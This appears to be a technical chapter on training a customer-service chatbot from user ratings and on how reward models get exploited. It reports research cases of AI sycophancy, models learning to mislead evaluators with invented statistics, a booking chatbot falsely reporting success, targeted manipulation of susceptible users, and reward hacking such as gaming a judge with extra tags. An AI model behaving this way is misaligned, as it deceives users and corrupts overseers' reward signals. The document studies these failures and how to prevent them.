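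*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar double test to reward models. It counts a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model ranked a pair of responses differently from people and editing the feature changed the scores as expected. Another test takes less work because it needs no editing. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The shop could similarly pair short replies that got a 5 with long replies on the same topic that got a 1, and check that the classifier scores the short ones higher.

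Checking word count alone can miss other surface features that a classifier uses as shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for such shortcuts automatically. In a benchmark of human preferences, most of the features it found concerned structure, such as the number of list items or whether a response exceeded a certain length. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest features were structural, and they were more typical of the rejected responses. Long, heavily formatted answers therefore don't win in every dataset, and a developer has to check whether these features go with higher or lower ratings in their own data.

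Rare features are difficult to detect in a small dataset. If 0.72% of replies contain "bye", as they did at Meta before training, then 10,000 rated replies include only 72 with the word. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the average rating of those 72 has a margin of error of about 0.23 points. The developer could easily miss a difference of 0.2 points, but at a penalty weight of 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of a "bye" by more than seven.

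The classifier's scores are a better way to find rare features, since the developer can generate and score as many replies as needed without asking users. Nie and colleagues routinely compare the candidate replies that their reward model accepts with those it rejects. A small team can do the same before any reinforcement learning. The untrained policy writes several replies to each of a few thousand prompts, and the team counts every word and formatting feature in the top-scoring replies and in the rest. This can reveal preferences that nobody thought to look for, such as one for mentioning goblins. If "bye" appears in 0.7% of all replies but in 1.4% of the top-scoring ones, one round of training on those will roughly double its frequency, and the next round will start from that higher frequency.

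## When users rate highly what does not serve them

A developer who removes every surface feature that the classifier overrates still has to deal with errors in the ratings themselves. For example, a customer may give a high rating to a false promise that a parcel will arrive tomorrow. If the customer rates the promise straight away, they can't yet check it, and the rating doesn't change when the parcel fails to arrive.

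Users often ask a chatbot about things they can't check, so they have to judge the reply by other signs, such as how confident it sounds or whether it fits what they already believed. People also enjoy hearing that they are right. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) can therefore earn high ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In one user-reported example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for "speaking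 your truth so clearly and powerfully".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing rewards. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

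OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Georgetown Law also cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates these causes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much harm the thumbs ratings did.

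Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, which were also the source of the new reward.

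### How much people reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether annotators' choices could cause sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict from these features which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage.

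The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the user with an explanation and a reply that agreed convincingly, which the researchers had selected from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred agreement 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model preferred agreement 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

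These crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's mistake. The participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) were closer to the position of a real user. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the forum. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

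| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Nobody had established who was at fault in the second experiment, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the chatbot had heard only their side, and its support still made them more certain they were right.

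An increase of 0.46 on a 7-point scale corresponds to about 0.3 on a 5-point scale. With a penalty weight of 0.1, even this small difference multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by e³, or about 20, under the formula for the best policy. A chatbot that takes the user's side in 20% of its replies would then do so in 83%.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three preference datasets, preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A developer should therefore test the classifier on prompts in which the user is wrong, since an average over all prompts mixes deserved agreement with sycophancy.

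### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. Let a be the share of replies that agree before training. If training reaches the best policy for a penalty weight β, that share changes by

a × (1 − a) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing replies, M₀ is the same average over the correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, a × (1 − a) is close to zero, so fine-tuning can increase agreement only slightly unless the penalty is very weak.

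Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that the shop insures every parcel, and the policy agrees in 20% of its replies. Corrections always score 3.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies are clumsy and score 3.0, but the tenth is charming and scores 4.8. The agreeing replies average 3.18, well below the corrections, and training has these effects:

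| β | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

Training makes the model slightly less sycophantic at β = 1, but at lower values of β most of its replies are the charming ones. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy at those values too.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Some of these higher scores are probably due to classifier error, since a reward model can get a fact wrong that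 its raters would have got right.

The paper conjectures, but does not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person may share the misconception. If so, satisfaction ratings are more likely than annotators' ratings to produce sycophancy, because users always rate replies to their own prompts.

Other research suggests that sycophancy mostly arises earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied three sycophancy tests to open models at successive stages of training. Much of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training often added little or nothing. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning, the later training meant to make models helpful and safe, amplified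 sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy then increased while others decreased. This research mostly concerns annotators' preferences, so it doesn't settle what effect users' ratings of their own conversations would have. Developers still have reason to measure sycophancy both before and after reinforcement learning, because otherwise they may blame the ratings for a fault the model already had.

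### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also reward wrong answers even when they are trying hard to be accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program to judge whether the output was correct, and they earned more for correct judgements.

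The team used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other a general model trained on users' comparisons of chatbots. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
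|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs judged correct, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

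The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not PPO.

Three minutes is too little time to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But a shop's customers have no passage to check and earn nothing for judging accurately. If the chatbot invents a clause in the returns policy, a customer will probably rate the reply by how well it explains the clause.

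### Ratings before and after the outcome

Even careful users can't see some faults when they rate a conversation. *RLHS* distinguishes between the value a user expects after a conversation and the value they eventually get. A chatbot can raise the first by making the user too optimistic. If the user rates the conversation only after seeing the outcome, false optimism no longer raises the rating.

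The main experiment used a shopping chatbot that had access to each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

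A 70-billion-parameter language model played the customer and compared conversations, and its comparisons provided the training data for a reward model. After PPO training on immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average satisfaction rating was about 4.9 out of 5, but its customers' average utility was −0.71.

The researchers trained a second chatbot on hindsight feedback, which the simulated customer gave only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. This chatbot had a lower rating than the first, about 3.8, but a higher utility, 0.18.

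The team then tested two 8-billion-parameter chatbots with 200 people, 100 for each chatbot. They had trained both on simulated comparisons, using a method that needs no separate reward model. Participants gave one rating right after deciding and another after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
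| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. Even a classifier that predicted these ratings perfectly would have been useless for finding out whether customers got what they needed.

How long to wait before asking for a rating depends on how quickly the consequences appear. The mathematical model in *RLHS* weights each future step γ times as much as the step before it, where γ is less than 1. A rating given N steps after the conversation can then leave out at most a share γ^(N+1) of the possible difference in value. With daily steps and γ = 0.9, that limit is 43% after 7 days and 4% after 30 days.

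The parcel shop could ask for its rating the day after the promised delivery date. Fewer customers would probably answer, and some would give a 1 because the courier had lost the parcel, whatever the chatbot had written. The ratings would be noisier, but training on them would no longer reward the chatbot for making promises that the courier won't keep. Simulating outcomes, as the researchers did, avoids the wait but requires a model that predicts them reasonably well.

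### Singling out susceptible users

Some users are more likely than others to give a high rating to a chatbot that harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot can tell which users these are. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on feedback from users simulated by a separate language model. This model assigned probabilities to ratings from 1 to 10, and the reward was the expected rating. Training raised the probability of the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations and lowered that of the lowest-scoring sixteenth, without using a policy gradient.

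In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about problems such as gambling or drug use. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. In a variant with equal numbers of both groups, the only visible difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this color preference to decide whom to encourage.

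The formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, so a policy that can recognise susceptible users from their prompts scores higher by treating them differently, however few there are. Such manipulation would be hard to detect from the average rating, because raising the ratings of 2% of users from 3 to 5 raises the overall average by only 0.04.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then more often discouraged users from booking.

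The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the booking system always failed, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a real service. They also gathered new simulated feedback in every round, whereas a frozen satisfaction classifier can pass on such behaviour only if it has already learned that certain users reward it. Two percent of 10,000 ratings is 200, which may be too few to learn the pattern from. A large service would have many more, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more information for recognising susceptible users.

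### Dishonest ratings

Some ratings don't reflect the rater's opinion. A customer might give a 1 to strengthen a claim for a refund, or an employee might give a 5 to improve the department's figures. Williams and colleagues also note that users may deliberately rate harmful replies highly to make the model produce more of them. They warn that users could, by accident or on purpose, train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with profiles similar to their own.

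A large dataset offers less protection against dishonest ratings than its size suggests. Suppose a shop has 100,000 ratings, but only 20 are for replies that recommend a particular repair service, and those average 3.0. Adding 20 dishonest ratings of 5 would raise that average to 4.0, though they make up only 0.02% of the data. The classifier also learns from similar replies, which could weaken the effect or spread it to other recommendations. Limiting how much each account counts helps if the dishonest ratings come from one account, but not if someone spreads them across many.

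Freezing the classifier prevents new dishonest ratings from affecting a training run that has already started, and gives the developer time to inspect the ratings first. But any dishonest ratings the developer misses will influence every update in that run.

### The case for user ratings

Only users know what they wanted and can tell whether the reply helped. An annotator who reads "My parcel is a week late" has to guess whether the customer wants a refund, a delivery date or an apology. Annotators also follow guidelines that a company writes in advance. If these require thorough answers and customers want one line, only the customers' ratings will reveal the mistake.

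Low ratings are particularly useful. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI wrote that thumbs feedback was often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A deceived user has no reason to complain, so deception is more likely to produce false high ratings than false low ones. Customers also give low ratings to accurate bad news and proper refusals, but a developer who reads a hundred conversations rated 1 will probably find real faults in many of them.

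Replacing users with annotators would not remove rating error. Wen and colleagues paid people for correct judgements, but after the model was trained, those people accepted most of its wrong answers to questions. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators do have one advantage, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it and so can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

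Real users may also reward pleasing falsehoods less than simulated users do. The 200 people in the *RLHS* study gave the misleading chatbot an immediate rating of 3.74 and the more truthful one 3.69, a difference well within the margin of error. In the simulations, the misleading chatbot led by more than a point, though the two gaps aren't directly comparable because the simulations used a different model and training method. Real people rated the more truthful chatbot higher only after they learned what they had bought.

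## Changes to the reward and checks on the result

A frozen satisfaction classifier keeps the errors that the policy learns to exploit. The most direct remedy is to deploy the new model, collect user ratings of its replies and retrain the classifier on them.

### Retraining on the new model's replies

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) gives an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. An agent can keep exploiting a frozen model's errors because no new feedback corrects them. The paper therefore suggests training the reward model in parallel with the agent, so that the reward model's training data includes the agent's new behavior.

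Retraining the classifier on ratings of the new chatbot's replies would quickly correct the score of the overrated apology from the earlier examples. The apology made up one in 1,000 of the old chatbot's replies, so 10,000 ratings covered about ten apologies. If half of the new chatbot's replies are apologies, 200 new ratings will cover about a hundred. At Meta, Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model as new batches of annotators' choices came in. The version trained on data up to November 2024 was 62% accurate on the December batch. Adding the December data raised this to 74% without lowering accuracy on older batches.

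New ratings don't help with rating error. If customers like false promises, retraining only adds more 5s for them.

Repeated retraining can go wrong even when the ratings are sound. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that when a policy's outputs are used to retrain the reward model, the policy influences its own future reward, which ordinary training ignores. In what they call alignment collapse, the policy exploits an error in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the error. In small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent true quality. There, the reward model learned from only the 50 most recent outputs, so a developer who keeps all the old ratings may face less risk.

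Their remedy adds a correction to each reply's reward. For a reward model trained on single ratings with squared error, a simplified version of the correction is proportional to

−(r − U) × g

where r is the predicted rating, U is the true quality and g is a positive number that measures how strongly retraining on the reply would change its predicted rating. Overrated replies lose reward and underrated ones gain it. Nobody knows U, but the direction in which the last retraining moved the prediction gives a clue. If it lowered the score of an apology from 4.8 to 4.1, the correction assumes that 4.1 is still too high and subtracts a multiple of 0.7.

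Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter policy with a small classifier, using a language model in place of human raters. Another language model compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the corrected policy beat ordinary retraining in 63% of comparisons when the correction used the simulated rater's true preferences, but in only 55% when it had to estimate them, as a developer would. With estimated preferences, nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5%. The experiment had no policy trained against a frozen classifier, so we can't tell from it whether retraining was better or worse than leaving the classifier alone.

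*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update the reward model without new ratings. The reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input. After every training step, the method updates a small part of the reward model, treating the highest-scoring reply in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one. Adding this to RLOO raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. But the preference labels come from the reward model's own scores. If it scores an apology highest, the update trains it to prefer apologies, so the method can't replace asking users.

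### Ensembles and cautious scores

Classifiers trained separately tend to make different random mistakes, so a high score from only one of them is suspicious. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of such a group, or ensemble. The plain average offers little protection, because one classifier that badly overrates a reply pulls the average up. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one classifier doesn't overrate the reply. The third option subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

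reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose three classifiers score replies to a customer whose parcel is late, and λ is 1:

| Reply | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to trace the parcel | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Long apology | 4.9, 4.6, 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Warm farewell without help | 4.5, 4.4, 4.6 | **4.5** | **4.4** | **4.5** | 2.5 |

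Both cautious scores rank the apology below the offer, but the average does not. None of the three methods identifies the farewell as a problem, because all the classifiers were trained on ratings from customers whose successful conversations ended with a farewell.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found the same pattern in experiments. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. A small team can't afford to pretrain its own classifiers, but it can fine-tune public models from different families.

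*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy converges to the best one for the true reward if the members' errors cancel out on average. If the members share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the best one for the biased reward. Rating error is a shared bias because every classifier learns it from the same users.

Results for small models are mixed. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the disagreement penalty with an ensemble of three reward models that together were about as large as the single one they replaced. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way to summarise Reddit posts beat human-written summaries 6% of the time, compared with 21% after training with the single reward model and 16% before reinforcement learning. The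 ensemble also did worse than the single model in three other summarisation tests, but better in both tests on general instructions. Using larger reward models didn't fix the poor result for the 1-billion-parameter policy. The researchers were testing a rival method of their own, but they tuned every method's settings in the same way.

Classifiers also disagree about good replies of a kind they have rarely seen, so cautious scores may discourage a useful clarifying question along with the apology.

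*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes ensembles for needing extra memory and computation. This overhead matters with large reward models, but small frozen classifiers need so little memory that a small project could easily run five.

### Capping and reshaping the reward

A simpler change is to cap the reward. In the earlier example of overoptimisation, the best policy at β = 0.1 wrote the overrated apology 58% of the time. If the developer caps scores at 4.3, the score of an excellent reply, the best policy writes apologies 0.9% of the time and excellent replies 93% of the time. The actual average rating rises from 2.95 to 4.25.

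The cap works well here because excellent replies were a hundred times more common than apologies before training, and giving both the same reward preserves that ratio. If the starting frequencies were reversed, the capped policy would write apologies 93% of the time. The developer also has to know where to put the cap, which can't be determined from the classifier's scores. Capping therefore suits errors that are rare and extreme, and does little about common surface features such as farewells.

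*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a smooth limit on the reward. The method subtracts the score of a reference reply to the same prompt from the score of the policy's reply, then passes the difference d through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The result never exceeds 1, and it grows more and more slowly once the policy's score passes the reference score. If the reward model was trained on pairwise comparisons, the result equals the predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's reply to the reference. Averaging over several reference replies makes the reward more stable.

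On a 1-to-5 scale, this formula is nearly linear. If the reference reply scores 3.8, replies that score 4.3 and 4.8 get rewards of 0.62 and 0.73, so the second half-point adds almost as much reward as the first. Multiplying the difference by 4 before applying the sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.98, so the second half-point adds only about a quarter as much as the first. The developer also has to readjust β, because the plain sigmoid shrinks differences between replies to about a quarter of their size.

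A limit can also apply to the policy's average score instead of to each reply's score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a form of PPO that raises the average of each reward only to a target, beyond which higher scores no longer mean better replies. The weight on each reward changes during training and can turn negative, which lowers an average that has passed its target. As with the cap, finding the target requires some measure of quality other than the classifier.

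### Separate rewards for accuracy and safety

The developer has to add a second reward, such as one for accuracy, to train the policy for anything that users' ratings leave out, because none of the changes so far does that. The parcel shop could compare each delivery date in a reply with the courier's records and give 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. Adding a second reward is one of the few countermeasures that address rating error.

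The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, as in Meta's training on heart reactions. Suppose a false promise gets a satisfaction score of 4.8 and an honest reply gets 3.5, and both predictions are correct. One reply in ten contains a false promise before training, and β is 0.2. The weight on accuracy then determines how the best policy behaves:

| Weight on accuracy | Share of false promises |
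|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.3 | 10% |
| 1.64 | 2% |

An accuracy reward with a weight of 1 looks substantial, but the policy still makes false promises three times as often as before training.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that training on a sum of rewards can fail even when each reward is correct. They trained models on mathematics with equal weights for a right answer, the required format and a suitable length. In five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three points. As correct answers became rare, fewer groups of replies contained one to learn from, which made it harder for accuracy to recover.

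Their solution adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 56% before training, 38% after training with fixed weights and 61% after training with adjusted ones. Format and length scores were about 70% with adjusted weights, compared with 94% with fixed ones. A satisfaction classifier's scores may be unstable simply because they are noisy, and the method would then give them more weight, which could harm training.

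A constraint lets the developer set the acceptable rate of harm and leaves the weight to the training program. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the best-known version, Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The policy then maximises helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping average harm below a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows how constraints and weighted rewards fit into one formula. Each constraint gets its own weight λ in the sum, and the program alternates between improving the policy and updating λ. For a 2% limit on false promises, the update could be

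new λ = old λ + step size × (share of false promises − 0.02), but never below 0

In the example above, λ would settle at about 1.64. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that, as expected, the weight rose during training while the policy exceeded the limit and fell once the policy was within it, and that a looser limit produced a more helpful but less harmless model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed weight, with a penalty that applies only while average harm is above the limit.

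A limit on average harm can be met even when the harm is concentrated on a few customers. A chatbot that always misleads 2% of customers meets the same 2% limit as one that misleads every customer 2% of the time. Some follow-up methods to Safe RLHF therefore restrict the whole distribution of harm or require that the limit hold with high confidence. If another learned model supplies the accuracy or safety score, the policy can exploit that model's errors too. A check against the courier's records is harder to exploit, though the policy could still avoid it by giving no date.

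### Training away from fragile scores

Two methods from 2026 leave the classifier as it is and change how the policy learns from it. Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply to language models, maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

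where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A long gradient means that a small change in the policy's weights would change the average reward a lot. The researchers argue that true quality changes gradually between similar replies, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error. Their proof assumes actions that vary continuously, which text doesn't, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

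In the first experiment, policies learned to follow general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged how often their replies beat reference replies. In the second, policies solved school mathematics problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with access to the correct answers scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives win rates for the first experiment and true accuracy for the second, both in per cent.

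| Task and size of policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, policies in the mathematics task learned to add extra brackets and new HTML tags, which caused the judge to wrongly give high scores. The gradient grew longer as the hacking began, so developers can log its length as a warning sign with almost no extra computation. The method also adds little time to training. In one set of runs, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

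These results come from policies of the right size and, in the mathematics task, a reward on the right scale. But GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preferences for the instruction task, so that part of the experiment can't be used to detect rating error. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour errors that are broad and flat. They didn't see this happen, but a satisfaction classifier could well have such errors. If a farewell adds 0.8 points to almost any reply, the method can't avoid the error by steering away from sharp peaks in the reward.

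The second method asks whether each reply's advantage has the right sign, because the sign determines whether training makes the reply more or less probable. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse it:

Δ = |A| / distance

A is the reply's advantage. The distance is measured from the encoder's list of numbers for this reply to the average list for all replies to the same prompt. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against.

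Suppose ε is 0.1 and two replies are both at a distance of 2. A reply with an advantage of 0.40 has Δ = 0.2, and its advantage shrinks to 0.20. A reply with an advantage of 0.05 has Δ = 0.025, and its advantage becomes −0.15. The method therefore makes some doubtful replies less probable rather than just ignoring them.

The formula works only if the score is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, as it is with a regression classifier. The expected rating from a five-class classifier isn't such a sum, so a developer using one would have to adapt the method.

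A larger model supplied the gold reward in the tests. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's output to a human-written one, in per cent:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | With the sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
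| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

In both instruction tests, ordinary training made the model worse and the sign method made it better. With Pythia 1B, the sign method's advantage was largest when the reward model had the least training data, which is encouraging for small projects. The sign method still needs a KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the gold reward. A developer has no gold reward and should expect smaller gains.

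Both methods target errors made by the classifier. If customers really rate a false promise highly, its score won't be a sharp peak or easy to reverse, so training will still reinforce making such promises.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds that the classifier overrates long replies can subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The researchers repeated each version four times.

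| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made replies shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in the runs without a penalty, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage.

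The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of replies can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or gone too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a new bias. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained models' outputs.

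After the parcel shop's developer removes the farewell bonus, the newly trained model may add apologies or exclamation marks instead, so the developer has to check its replies for them.

### Ranking and filtering instead of reinforcement learning

A developer can also keep the classifier but give the policy less opportunity to exploit it. Nie and colleagues did this with the two models of user reactions that they kept. For each prompt, a language model writes several candidate replies, and the scoring model picks the best. If that reply scores above a threshold, the team adds it to a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. They rebuild this dataset from recent conversations for every new version of the chatbot.

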